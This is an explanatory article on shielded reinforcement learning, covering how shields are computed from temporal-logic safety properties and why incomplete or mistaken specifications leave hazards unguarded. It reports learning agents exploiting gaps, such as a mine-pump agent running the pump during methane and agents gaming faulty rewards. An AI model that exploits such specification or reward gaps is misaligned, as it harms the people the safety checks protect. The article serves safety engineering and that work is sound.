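# Incomplete and mistaken safety specifications in shielded reinforcement learning

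## How a shield is computed from a written safety property

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. While it is still exploring, it will sometimes take dangerous actions, such as flooding a building or crashing a drone. Shielding is one way to prevent this. A shield sits between the agent and its environment and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a breach of a written safety property. Engineers compute the shield in advance from that property and a simplified model of the environment. The computation comes with a proof that the agent will not break the property, however badly it has learned.

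The proof applies to the safety property as written. If that property omits a hazard or expresses the intended requirement with the wrong formula, the shield enforces it anyway and the proof stays valid, but the harm can still happen. The inputs and outputs of the shield computation show how this happens. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted for learning agents an idea that two of them had earlier proposed, with other co-authors, for ordinary reactive programs. Their worked example, a hot-water tank, is small enough to follow by hand.

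### The learning loop and where the shield goes

Water enters the tank through a valve, which the agent can open or shut once a second. A heater keeps the stored water warm. Its energy use depends on how full the tank is, but the designers do not know the exact relationship, so they want the agent to learn to control the valve in a way that uses little energy.

The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. At step t the agent observes the state s_t and chooses an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state s_{t+1} with probability P(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) and gives the agent a reward r_t. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks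 for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards Σ γ^t r_t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives less weight to distant rewards.

A shield restricts the agent's actions and leaves the reward unchanged. Another approach is to subtract points from the reward whenever the tank overflows. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by several of the researchers who developed shielding, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note that such penalties may make an agent safer but don't guarantee safety. During exploration the agent does not yet know what its actions lead to, and even after training it could still choose an unsafe one.

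A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks from the list. This is mathematically the same as giving the agent a new MDP with the unsafe actions deleted. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, passes the agent's chosen action to the environment if it is safe and substitutes a safe one if not. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms can. Post-shielding works even with a finished policy that can't be retrained, and the agent doesn't need any information about the shield.

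When the shield replaces the agent's action with another, the designers must decide what reward to assign to the rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options, penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. The second option may well produce a policy that constantly chooses unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training.

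### Writing the property in temporal logic

The shield needs its safety property in a form that a program can process. Alshiekh and colleagues use linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of states. An LTL formula describes a trace, which is an endless sequence of moments, each with a list of the facts that hold at that moment. The facts are labels such as "open", "close" or "level < 100". On top of the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), LTL has operators that refer to time:

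- G, "always": G(level < 100) holds if the level is below 100 at every moment from now on.
- F, "eventually": F(open) holds if the valve is open now or at some later moment.
- X, "next": X(close) holds if the valve is shut one step from now.
- U, "until": close U (level < 10) holds if the level drops below 10 at some moment and the valve is shut at every moment before that.

The requirements on the tank are that it must never run dry, must never exceed its capacity of 100 litres, and must not wear out its valve. To protect the valve, each new setting has to last at least three seconds. With one step per second, the whole specification is a conjunction of four parts:

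```
G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The third line requires that if the valve is open now and shut one step from now, it must also be shut two and three steps from now, which makes three seconds in all. The last line sets the same requirement for opening the valve.

All four parts are safety properties, meaning that every trace that violates one has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the tank has overflowed, nothing that happens later undoes the violation. The same is true of a valve that reopened after one second, so a safety property can involve timing as well as single bad states. F(open) is instead a liveness property. However long the valve has stayed shut, it might still open, so no finite stretch of behaviour proves a violation. Könighofer and colleagues give the example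 of a drone that should eventually reach its destination. A shield can secure a liveness property only under extra assumptions, by keeping the agent out of states where success has become impossible and relying on the agent to explore enough to succeed.

The restriction to safety properties matters because a shield intervenes before a violation, which is possible only if the violation occurs at a definite moment.

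### From the formula to a game

Synthesis starts by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one moment at a time and enters an error state as soon as the property fails. For the tank, the automaton needs six states besides the error state. They record whether the valve is open or shut, and whether it has been that way for one second, two, or three or more. An attempt to shut a valve that opened one second ago leads straight to the error state. The automaton distinguishes only three ranges of water level: below 1, from 1 to 99, and above 99. A tank with half a litre in it therefore counts as dry, which is slightly stricter than the formula's "level > 0".

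The environment abstraction describes how the water behaves, which the formula does not. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and zero when it is shut. The outflow is always between 0 and 1 litres per second. So in one second the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres with the valve open, and fall by 0 to 1 litres with it shut. Alshiekh and colleagues write this as a second automaton with 100 states, one per litre. The automaton has no probabilities and does not include the heater. It must be conservative, meaning that it permits everything the real tank can do, though it may also permit things the real tank never does.

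The next step combines the two automata into a game between two players. In each round the environment player picks the next observation, here the water level, and the system player picks the valve setting. Each position in the game pairs a state of the property automaton with a state of the abstraction. The system player loses if the property automaton ever reaches its error state. If the environment player makes a move that the abstraction rules out, such as a rising level behind a shut valve, the game moves to a "paradise" state where the system player has won for good, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. With six valve histories, 100 levels, one error state and one paradise state, the tank game has 6 × 100 + 2 = 602 states.

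Solving the game means finding the states from which the system player can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment player does. The method works backwards from the unsafe states, which it marks first. It then marks every state where, whichever action the system takes, the environment has a reply that leads to a marked state. It repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues note that the computation time grows in proportion to the size of the game graph.

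In the published version of their paper, Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the marking with a fragment of the tank game. In the first state, the tank holds 1 litre and the valve has been shut for two seconds. The valve rule requires it to stay shut for one more second, during which a litre may drain away and leave the tank dry. Opening the valve early breaks the rule, so both actions fail and the state is marked. In the second state, the tank holds 2 litres and the valve has been shut for one second. The valve must stay shut and the level may drop to 1 litre, which leads to the first state, so the second is marked too. In the third state, the tank holds 3 litres and the valve has been open long enough to be allowed to shut. Shutting it may lead to the second state, but leaving it open does no harm. The third state therefore stays in the winning region, and the shield removes only the action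 "close" from it.

The shield blocks shutting the valve at 3 litres because the abstraction allows this to cause a violation three seconds later. Alshiekh and colleagues compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The shield blocks the action even though it might turn out to be safe, for example if nobody draws hot water for a second.

In each position and for each observation, the shield then permits exactly those actions that lead to a position in the winning region. A post-shield passes a permitted action through and replaces any other with a fixed action that stays in the region. For the tank, the shield reduces to a few thresholds. Alshiekh and colleagues give the thresholds 93 and 4, and the other two in the table follow from the same flow rates. All four assume that the valve has already held its setting for three seconds.

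| Action | Worst case | When the shield permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Open a shut valve | 3 seconds at +2 litres | Level at most 93 (93 + 3 × 2 = 99) |
| Leave an open valve open | 1 second at +2 litres | Level at most 97 (97 + 2 = 99) |
| Shut an open valve | 3 seconds at −1 litre | Level at least 4 (4 − 3 × 1 = 1) |
| Leave a shut valve shut | 1 second at −1 litre | Level at least 2 (2 − 1 = 1) |

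None of these numbers appears in the specification, so a person who checks the formula line by line will not find them. The 93 follows from the capacity limit, the valve rule and the maximum inflow, and changing any one of the three would change it. Between the thresholds, the agent can take any action that obeys the three-second rule, and it looks for the cheapest way to run the heater within that range.

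### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that shields built this way are correct, meaning that every trace the environment, the shield and the learner can jointly produce satisfies the specification, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. Play starts in the winning region. From any position there, and for any next observation the abstraction allows, at least one action keeps play in the region. The shield permits only such actions, so the property automaton can reach its error state only if the environment first does something the abstraction excludes.

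This depends on three conditions listed in the paper. An MDP must be able to describe the environment, someone must have built an abstraction that covers the environment's behaviour, and the learner must be able to take the shield's internal state as part of its input. The third condition has more to do with learning than with safety. It means that the shield and environment can be treated together as one larger MDP, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges behind a shield, provided that how the shield substitutes actions does not change over time.

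A shield also depends on two less obvious conditions. First, the starting position must lie in the winning region. If the specification is not realizable, meaning that no controller could satisfy it against every behaviour the model allows, no shield can be computed, and Könighofer and colleagues mention lowering the safety requirement as a practical remedy. Second, the labels must be true of the world. According to the same review, a shield can keep the system out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

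Minimal interference is the claim that the shield blocks an action only if, in some MDP consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action leads to a violation with non-zero probability no matter what the learner does afterwards. The proof builds such an MDP by giving equal probability to every next step that the abstraction allows. If the environment player can force a violation, it happens after finitely many steps, because the property is a safety property, and each of those steps has non-zero probability in this MDP.

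"Minimal" is therefore relative to the abstraction. If the household never drew more than half a litre per second, shutting the valve at 3 litres would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it because the model allows an outflow of up to 1 litre per second. A coarse model restricts the agent more than safety requires. A model that omits something the environment does is worse, because the correctness guarantee no longer holds. Both theorems take the specification as given, and neither covers intent, the set of behaviours that the people responsible would accept as safe.

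### Replacing "never" with a risk threshold

A shield of this kind treats an unlikely event exactly like a likely one, and in some environments that leaves the agent with nothing it may do. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of sensors that fail now and then. A model without failures is too optimistic, and a worst-case model in which the sensor may fail at every step is too pessimistic to be of use. A probabilistic shield keeps the transition probabilities in the model and blocks an action only if its risk is too high. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

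risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · p_min(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and p_min(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within the remaining h − 1 steps that any policy can achieve from s′. In words, it is the chance of a violation within h steps if the agent takes this action now and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield permits the action if the risk does not exceed a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds it, the pre-shield falls back on the least risky ones.

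Suppose the tank's level moves in whole litres, and each second an open valve has an independent one in ten chance of raising it by the full 2 litres. Opening the valve at level 94 then causes an overflow only if this happens three seconds in a row, which has a probability of 0.001. The original shield forbids the move, but a shield with a threshold of 0.01 would allow it.

The shield measures risk over only h steps because, over an unlimited period, even a rare accident often becomes close to certain, and any threshold below 1 would then block every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the approach, adds that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. Its version uses a relative threshold, blocking an action whose risk is too many times that of the safest action in the same state.

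A shield that limits the risk of each action separately can still let the risk of the whole run exceed its limit. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent chooses at each of four steps between a safe action and one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the total risk is supposed to stay at or below 10 per cent. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could take only safe actions from then on. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, chance of disaster.

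*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the two older theorems as requirements that a shield make every policy safe and leave every already safe policy unchanged. A shield can meet both requirements when the permitted risk is zero. For any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, the paper proves that there are MDPs in which no shield can meet both, whatever its design. Its counterexample has five states. The agent moves at random to one of two states, each of which offers a fatal action and a harmless one, and the limit on total risk is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the two states is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. A shield that observes the agent in one state cannot tell what the agent would have done in the other.

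A shield can still bound the total risk if the agent supplies that missing information. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) attaches a risk budget to the state and requires the agent to specify, with each action, how much of the budget it will carry into each possible next state. The sum of these amounts, each weighted by the probability of reaching that state, may not exceed the current budget. The total probability of a violation then stays below the chosen limit during and after training, if the safety-relevant transition probabilities are known.

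Software now automates most of this process. The Python library that Pranger and Könighofer describe takes a model file, a threshold and a property, and computes the risk of every action in every state. For example, the property `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` specifies the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. For one family of test environments, the library also generates the model. The user still has to write the property, and the model has to define which states count as "unsafe".

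## What the guarantee says when the property is incomplete or wrong

The correctness and minimal interference theorems both take the formula as given. Comparing the set of behaviours that the formula allows with the set of intended behaviours, called the intent, shows what the theorems leave open. A behaviour of the tank is a complete record of its water levels and valve settings over time.

### Two sets of behaviours

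Let L(φ) be the set of behaviours that the formula φ allows, and let I be the set we intend to allow. The formula is right only if the two sets are equal. A behaviour in L(φ) but not in I is an unguarded hazard, because φ does not require the shield to prevent it. If φ instead excludes a behaviour in I, the shield prevents something harmless, which is a needless restriction.

A formula can have either fault without the other. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small programming task. The program receives a list of numbers and must return the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. One formula accepts the right answer for every list but also accepts −1 for every list. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, it accepts both −1 and the right answer, 1 (counting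 positions from 0). Another formula never accepts −1, so it rejects the right answer for a list in ascending order.

Dai and colleagues call a formula "sound" if it admits only intended behaviours and "complete" if it admits all of them. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, swaps the two meanings, so the terms "hazard" and "restriction" are less confusing here. According to both papers, no program can check a formula directly against the user's intent, since only the user knows it.

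A needless restriction reduces performance, and a severe one makes synthesis fail. Suppose someone typed 50 seconds instead of 3 as the minimum time between valve changes. Opening the valve would then require room for 50 × 2 = 100 litres, which the tank never has. The valve could never safely open, the tank would eventually run dry, and the synthesis program would report that no shield exists. If someone typed 2 instead of 3, the restriction would be too weak, but synthesis would still succeed. The agent would have more freedom than intended, and the mistake might go unnoticed until the valve wore out.

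### What the shield must let through

A shield also blocks some behaviours in L(φ) because they satisfy the formula only by luck, such as shutting the valve at 3 litres when nobody happens to draw water. It may therefore prevent an omitted hazard by accident, if reaching that hazard means leaving the winning region. It must allow all other omitted hazards.

A minimally interfering shield does not block an action that leads to a harm the formula omits, provided the agent can still satisfy the formula afterwards, whatever the modelled environment does. Under the theorem, the shield may block an action only if the action puts the formula at risk in some environment that fits the model. Könighofer and colleagues list this permissiveness among the strengths of shielding, since an agent that attempts no unsafe action (as defined by the specification) acts as if there were no shield.

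A designer can give up minimal interference to gain some protection against omissions. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) describes a shield that generalizes from actions known to be unsafe and blocks others it classes with them, including some that no user specified. The paper says users still have to supply the fundamental safety information. Such a shield depends on its generalizations being right, and wrong ones can block harmless actions.

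Leaving a hazard open matters more when the agent has a reason to go there, and a learning agent often does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this for objectives in general. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, all of which compete for a limited resource. A machine optimizes an objective that includes only some of them. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise an included one and score higher, so the state would not be final.

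Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person values the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the machine ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, for a total of about 14.1.

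The theorem is about objectives, not shields, and it applies only when the attributes compete. For a shielded agent, the attributes at risk are those missing from both the reward and the specification. Valve wear could easily be one of them. In the simulation Alshiekh and colleagues used to test their tank shield, energy consumption depended only on the state, so a reward based only on energy consumption would not penalize switching the valve.

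Suppose the heater is cheapest to run at one particular water level, and that water flows in at 1.5 litres per second when the valve is open and flows out at a constant 0.5. The level then rises by 1 litre per second with the valve open and falls by half a litre per second with it shut. If the agent opens the valve for one second in every three, the level varies by only 1 litre, but the valve changes 40 times a minute. Under the three-second rule, the agent must keep the valve open for at least three seconds, then shut it for six to bring the level back down. The level then varies by 3 litres, but the valve changes only about 13 times a minute. Without the rule, the agent would earn more reward by switching rapidly, which destroys the valve.

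*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar effect in agents trained on a simulated mine pump. The specification guarantees that the pump runs in the step after the water is high and is off in the step after methane appears, because pumping could ignite the gas. For comparison, two agents trained behind shields that each enforced only one of these guarantees. Each shield kept its guarantee in every run, but both agents scored zero on the full task.

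During training, high water and methane never occurred together, so the two guarantees did not conflict, and an agent whose shield enforced both succeeded every time. The agent behind the high-water shield must therefore have run the pump while methane was present at some point in every training run. Its reward penalised switching, electricity use and high water. The reward did not depend on methane, and that omission was enough to produce the dangerous behaviour without rewarding it.

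A faulty reward can also do damage even when the safety property has no faults. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a reward that fails to capture the real objective.

### Errors in the clauses

Small changes to the tank's formula show how the common errors differ. The limits in the table again assume that the valve has already held its setting for the minimum time.

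| Specification | Highest level for opening the valve | Lowest level for shutting it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 93 | 4 | At most 20 valve changes a minute |
| Both valve clauses missing | 97 | 2 | Up to 60 valve changes a minute |
| Two seconds instead of three | 95 | 3 | Up to 30 valve changes a minute |
| Capacity 90 instead of 100 | 83 | 4 | The top 10 litres go unused |
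| G missing from both level clauses | No limit | No limit | The tank may overflow or run dry |

A missing clause removes a requirement and also changes the limits that the other clauses produce. Without the valve clauses, the shield has to plan only one second ahead. It can let the valve open at 97 litres, because 97 + 2 = 99, and shut at 2 litres, because 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who tested this shield only for overflows and dry tanks would find nothing wrong, because the water level stays within its bounds even though the valve may switch every second.

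A specification can contain the right clause with the wrong duration or threshold. If the writer leaves out the last part of each valve clause, the one with three X operators, the result is the two-second rule. The limits become 95 and 3, since 95 + 2 × 2 = 99 and 3 − 2 × 1 = 1, and the shield is too lenient. Writing the capacity as 90 makes the shield too strict, because the highest permitted level is then 89 and the upper limit is 89 − 3 × 2 = 83.

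A wrong operator can remove nearly all of the protection. An LTL formula applies only to the first moment of a trace unless an operator extends it. If the writer puts "level < 100" where "G(level < 100)" belongs, the clause requires only that the tank is not full at the start. If the tank starts at 50 litres and nobody draws any water, an open valve can fill it in 25 seconds, and the shield will not intervene. The valve clauses still have their G, so the shield would still enforce the timing of valve changes while the tank overflows. Experiments discussed later measure how often people leave this operator out.

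The operator may also be present but cover too little. By the usual convention, G applies only to what directly follows it, so "G level > 0 ∧ level < 100" requires the level to be above 0 at all times but below 100 only at the start. Putting brackets around both conditions fixes this. Lahiri describes a specification from ordinary programming, for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, and expert reviewers had rated it as strong. But it used "only if" where it needed "if and only if", so it also accepted results that left out common elements.

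Some errors in a formula do not show in the shield at all. Suppose the writer remembers that the valve must be shut three steps from now but forgets the step in between:

```
G((open ∧ X close) → XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XXX open)
```

A valve that switches between open and shut every second satisfies both lines, so the formula allows the behaviour it was meant to prevent. If the valve is open at step 0 and shut at step 1, it is shut again at step 3, as the first line requires, and the same pattern holds from every later step.

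Yet the shield computed from it behaves like the correct one. Under these two lines, a valve that holds a setting for only one second must alternate forever. If nobody draws water, the level then rises by 2 litres every two seconds until the tank overflows. The shield prevents this by never letting the alternation begin, and the limits remain 93 and 4. Testing one shield thoroughly therefore does not establish that its formula is right, since this error would appear only if someone reused the clauses in a system where alternation did not endanger the level.

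### Hazards without a label

Rewriting the formula can correct all the errors described so far, but not a missing label, because without that label no formula can express the requirement.

Let f be the function that assigns labels to states. Take two runs, s₀ s₁ s₂ … and t₀ t₁ t₂ …, with the same actions and the same labels at every step, so that f(sᵢ) = f(tᵢ) for all i. Every LTL formula over these labels and actions then has the same truth value at the same position in both runs. The proof builds up from the smallest formulas to larger ones:

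- A single label holds at position i if it belongs to f(sᵢ), which is the same set as f(tᵢ). The actions are the same by assumption.
- The truth of "not φ" or "φ and ψ" at position i depends only on the truth of φ and ψ there, which is the same in both runs.
- The truth of X φ at position i depends only on φ at position i + 1, and that of φ U ψ depends only on φ and ψ from position i onwards.

G and F can be defined with these operators, so the list covers all of LTL. Replacing one state in a run with another that has the same label therefore never changes whether a formula is true. If people would accept one of the two runs as harmless and reject the other as hazardous, every formula either forbids the first or allows the second.

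A more expressive logic would not help, since any property of label sequences has the same limit. The shield cannot compensate either. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, it determines which actions to permit based on the current label and its internal state, which depends only on past labels and actions. Their correctness theorem therefore guarantees that the sequence of labels and actions satisfies the specification, but it does not cover differences between states that the labels do not record.

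Alshiekh and colleagues do not discuss scalding, but it is easy to add to their water tank example. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres of water, at 60 degrees in one run and 95 degrees in another. The labels record only the range of the water level, so both runs have the same label, and no clause could forbid the second without also forbidding the first. A formula could use the valve's history as a rough substitute for temperature, since opening the valve lets in fresh water, but only to the extent that the history determines the temperature.

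To guard against scalding, the designers would need a thermometer, a label "too hot" and a clause G(¬too hot). They would also need to add the heater to the environment abstraction. If they know nothing about how the temperature changes, a conservative abstraction must allow the water to become too hot at any moment. The environment player could then always violate the new clause, so no shield would exist. Adding a label therefore usually requires modelling another part of the world.

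Labels can also be too coarse. In the mine pump simulation by Georgescu and colleagues, the water level is labelled high above 10 units and can rise to 18. Levels of 11 and 17 have the same label, so the specification cannot require more urgent action at 17.

Designers deliberately leave features out of the model because smaller models are easier to compute with. Könighofer and colleagues recommend dropping whatever is irrelevant to safety, such as temperature and the goal's position for a delivery drone. That is reasonable if collisions are the only hazard. If batteries losing power in the cold is also a concern, temperature becomes relevant, but it cannot appear in a formula written for the smaller model.

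### Risk per step and risk per mission

Probabilistic shields allow a further error, in which designers apply a limit meant for a whole mission to each step separately. In the four-step example of Könighofer and colleagues, where the risky action has a 10 per cent chance of disaster each time, the intended requirement is:

P(disaster within four steps, counted from the start) ≤ 0.1

A policy that always takes the risky action at most once meets this limit. The shield applies a different test at every step:

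lowest achievable P(disaster in the remaining steps, after this action) ≤ 0.1

The risky action passes this test each time, so the total probability of disaster can rise from 0.1 after the first step to 0.19, 0.271 and finally about 0.34. The mission is then more than three times as dangerous as intended, even though the shield applied its test correctly at every step.

Könighofer and colleagues knowingly accept this. They consider whether the shield should allow the risky action at the second step, allow it only if the agent did not take it at the first step, or forbid it altogether. Forbidding it works in this example, but in general it leads to situations where the shield blocks every action even though safe policies exist. Rules that take the first step into account tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they penalize the agent for a risk that has already passed without harm.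 Könighofer and colleagues therefore allow the action, in keeping with the principle behind the original shields.

Once an agent has survived the first three steps, only the fourth can still harm it, so it is fair to disregard the past risks at that point. But a risk limit for the whole mission applies from the start, when all four risks are still ahead. The shield does what the designers intended if they wanted to limit the risk of each decision, but if they entered a mission limit as a threshold for single steps, they formalized the wrong requirement.

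Heck and colleagues measured how far the actual risk can exceed the permitted risk. In one of their test problems, a power management task, the agent should serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. With the permitted risk set at 1 per cent, a shield that evaluated each action separately changed none of a greedy agent's choices, and the agent reached a bad state with a probability of 47.9 per cent. A shield that took the agent's history into account kept the risk at 1 per cent while allowing 79 per cent of the agent's choices.

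Another repair is to divide the mission limit among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risk budgets of all steps add up to at most ε, and a backup policy is safe enough at the start, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several accidents is never more than the sum of their probabilities. In the four-step example, equal budgets of 0.025 would rule out the risky action at every step, while putting the whole 0.1 into the first step would permit it only there. In a run with no fixed end, the budgets have to shrink, for instance by half at each step, so the shield soon allows hardly any risk.

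*ProSh* (2025) instead pairs each state with a budget for the expected discounted cost that the agent may still incur. Discounting gives less weight to later harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a disaster at step 100 counts about 37 per cent as much as one at the start. A limit on discounted cost is therefore different from a limit on the probability of disaster, and designers who want to limit that probability have to check that their specification does so.

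### A wrong property and a wrong model

Könighofer and colleagues describe shielding's dependence on a model as a drawback. People must understand the problem well and articulate it, they write, and if the model wrongly treats a state as safe, the shield will not stop the agent from reaching it. More generally, a shield cannot prevent dangerous behaviour if the model fails to capture an aspect of the world that matters for safety.

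This warning covers two different mistakes. In their construction, the safety property becomes part of the model, as a set of states marked unsafe. If the marks are wrong, the error is in the property, as when the tank's property leaves out the valve clauses. An error in the dynamics means that the model is wrong about which actions lead to the marked states, even though the marks are right. An example is assuming a maximum inflow of 2 litres per second when the pipe can deliver 3.

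Georgescu and colleagues tested the effect of an error in the modelled dynamics using the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must never run out of oxygen. Their original model assumed that the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step under water. In the evaluation, it used two units per step once the supply had fallen to 48. Shields computed from the original model succeeded in every training run but in at most 1 per cent of the evaluation runs. A shield computed in advance from a corrected model succeeded in all the evaluation runs. The oxygen requirement was the same throughout, and rewording it would not have prevented the failures.

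Errors in the dynamics have the advantage that they can show up while the system is running. If the model allows a rise of at most 2 litres per second and the level rises by 3, the observation contradicts the model. Alshiekh and colleagues note that such an event proves the abstraction wrong. Georgescu and colleagues use this in a monitor that compares observations with the assumptions and triggers recomputation of the shield when an assumption fails. The monitor can detect only discrepancies that the labels record. It also cannot refute an assumption that something will eventually happen, so if the event is long overdue, it only issues a warning.

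No such contradiction arises when the property is wrong. If the level clauses lack their G and the tank overflows, the water behaves as the model predicts and the agent does what the formula allows, so a monitor that compares the run with both finds no mismatch. Detecting the error takes information from outside the specification, such as a complaint, an accident or a person who reviews the behaviour and rejects it.

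Methods that make shields robust to errors in the dynamics do not protect against errors in the property. For example, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves guarantees that hold even if an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted range, but it takes the property as given.

Correcting the dynamics can also require people to reconsider what they want. The original mine pump specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When Georgescu and colleagues let both occur at once, one guarantee required the pump to run and the other required it to be off. Weakening either guarantee resolves the contradiction. They weakened the high-water guarantee, so that high water requires the pump to run only when there is no methane, because they assumed that pumping in methane is highly dangerous. A synthesis program can detect the conflict,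 but someone who knows the intent has to decide whether preventing an explosion matters more than preventing a flood.

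## Specifications that can be satisfied without doing what was meant

A formula can address the right hazard with the right operators and still provide no protection, because the system satisfies it trivially. Sometimes the condition of an "if … then" clause never arises. In other cases, the formula constrains the controller only if an assumption about the environment holds, and the controller can make that assumption false.

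### Clauses whose condition never arises

A program that shares a printer among several users might have the requirement G(request → X grant), which means that whenever a user sends a request, the program must grant it one step later. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a run without requests satisfies the formula even if the program cannot grant anything, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

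The same can happen to a clause in a shield. Suppose the tank's designers add a label "warning", which should be true when the level is above 90 litres, and the clause G(warning → X close), which requires the valve to be shut one second after any warning. Together with the three-second rule, this clause lowers the highest level at which a shut valve may be opened from 93 litres to 88. If the valve opened at 89 litres, one second of inflow could bring the level to 91 and trigger the warning, and the valve would have to shut after only two seconds.

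If someone types 900 instead of 90 in the definition of the label, the warning is false at every level the tank can reach. Synthesis still succeeds and the clause holds in every run, but the shield is the same as it would be without the clause, with the limit back at 93.

The standard test for this problem comes from model checking, which automatically checks whether a finished system satisfies a formula. Model checkers produce a counterexample when the system fails, but most give no evidence when it passes, even though the pass may be due to an error in the model or the formula. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003), therefore check whether every part of the formula affects the result. They replace a part with the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. If the system still passes, that part did not affect the result.

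Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, state the rule for choosing the value. A part under an even number of negations becomes false, and a part under an odd number becomes true. The condition of an implication stands under one negation, because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". For the printer, the rule gives two tests:

| Part | Replacement | Resulting formula | What it means if the system still passes |
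|---|---|---|---|
| grant | false | G(¬request) | Nobody ever sends a request |
| request | true | G(X grant) | The program grants at every step after the first, whether or not anyone asked |

In the tank example, replacing "close" with false turns the new clause into G(¬warning). The tank with the mistyped label satisfies this formula, so the test flags the clause, and the designers can ask why the warning never occurs. If the label works, Kupferman and Vardi's method can supply an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the clause and contains a warning.

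Passing the test is weak evidence, since it takes only one run in which the part matters. A flagged clause may also be harmless. For example, G(overflow → X alarm) is always vacuous behind a working shield, because the shield prevents the overflow. The test can also miss a redundancy if it replaces only one occurrence at a time. In an example from Fisman and colleagues, (¬busy ∧ ack) ∨ (busy ∧ ack) is equivalent to "ack", but the test detects this only if it replaces both occurrences of "busy" together and lets them take any value.

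Shield synthesis starts from the formula, so the designers have no finished system to test. Fisman and colleagues call a formula inherently vacuous if replacing part of it yields a simpler formula with the same meaning. They imagine a novice who wants to say that an error signal, once on, stays on forever, and writes G(error → (error U error)). But "error U error" is true whenever "error" is, so every trace satisfies the formula. A copying slip could do similar damage to the tank's specification. If the fourth line is a copy of the third, the valve must stay shut for three seconds after closing but may shut again one second after opening. A check for inherent vacuity finds the duplicate because deleting it leaves the specification's meaning unchanged.

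Fisman and colleagues also look for parts of a specification that a controller could do without. G(req → F(grant₁ ∨ grant₂)) remains realizable without grant₂, so a synthesized controller might never issue that grant. Designers who want every request to receive both grants have to write G(req → (F grant₁ ∧ F grant₂)). For systems with inputs, this check takes doubly exponential time, which is no worse than deciding whether the specification is realizable. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, developed a version for the GR(1) specifications described below and found that vacuities were common in published benchmarks.

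A check on the formula alone would miss the mistyped warning label, because G(warning → X close) is meaningful by itself. Its condition is impossible only in the designers' model of the tank, so they have to include the environment abstraction in the check to see that the clause has no effect.

### Making the assumption false

Many specifications guarantee certain system behavior only if the environment meets certain assumptions. A delivery robot can't be guaranteed to deliver anything if every door might stay locked forever. GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1), is a widely used fragment of LTL for such specifications. *Spectra* (2019), a paper on a language for writing them, explains that assumptions and guarantees can each concern the initial state, every step, or what must happen infinitely often. The requirement that p happen infinitely often is written GF p and is a liveness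 property. Synthesis from GR(1) takes singly exponential time, compared with doubly exponential time for full LTL.

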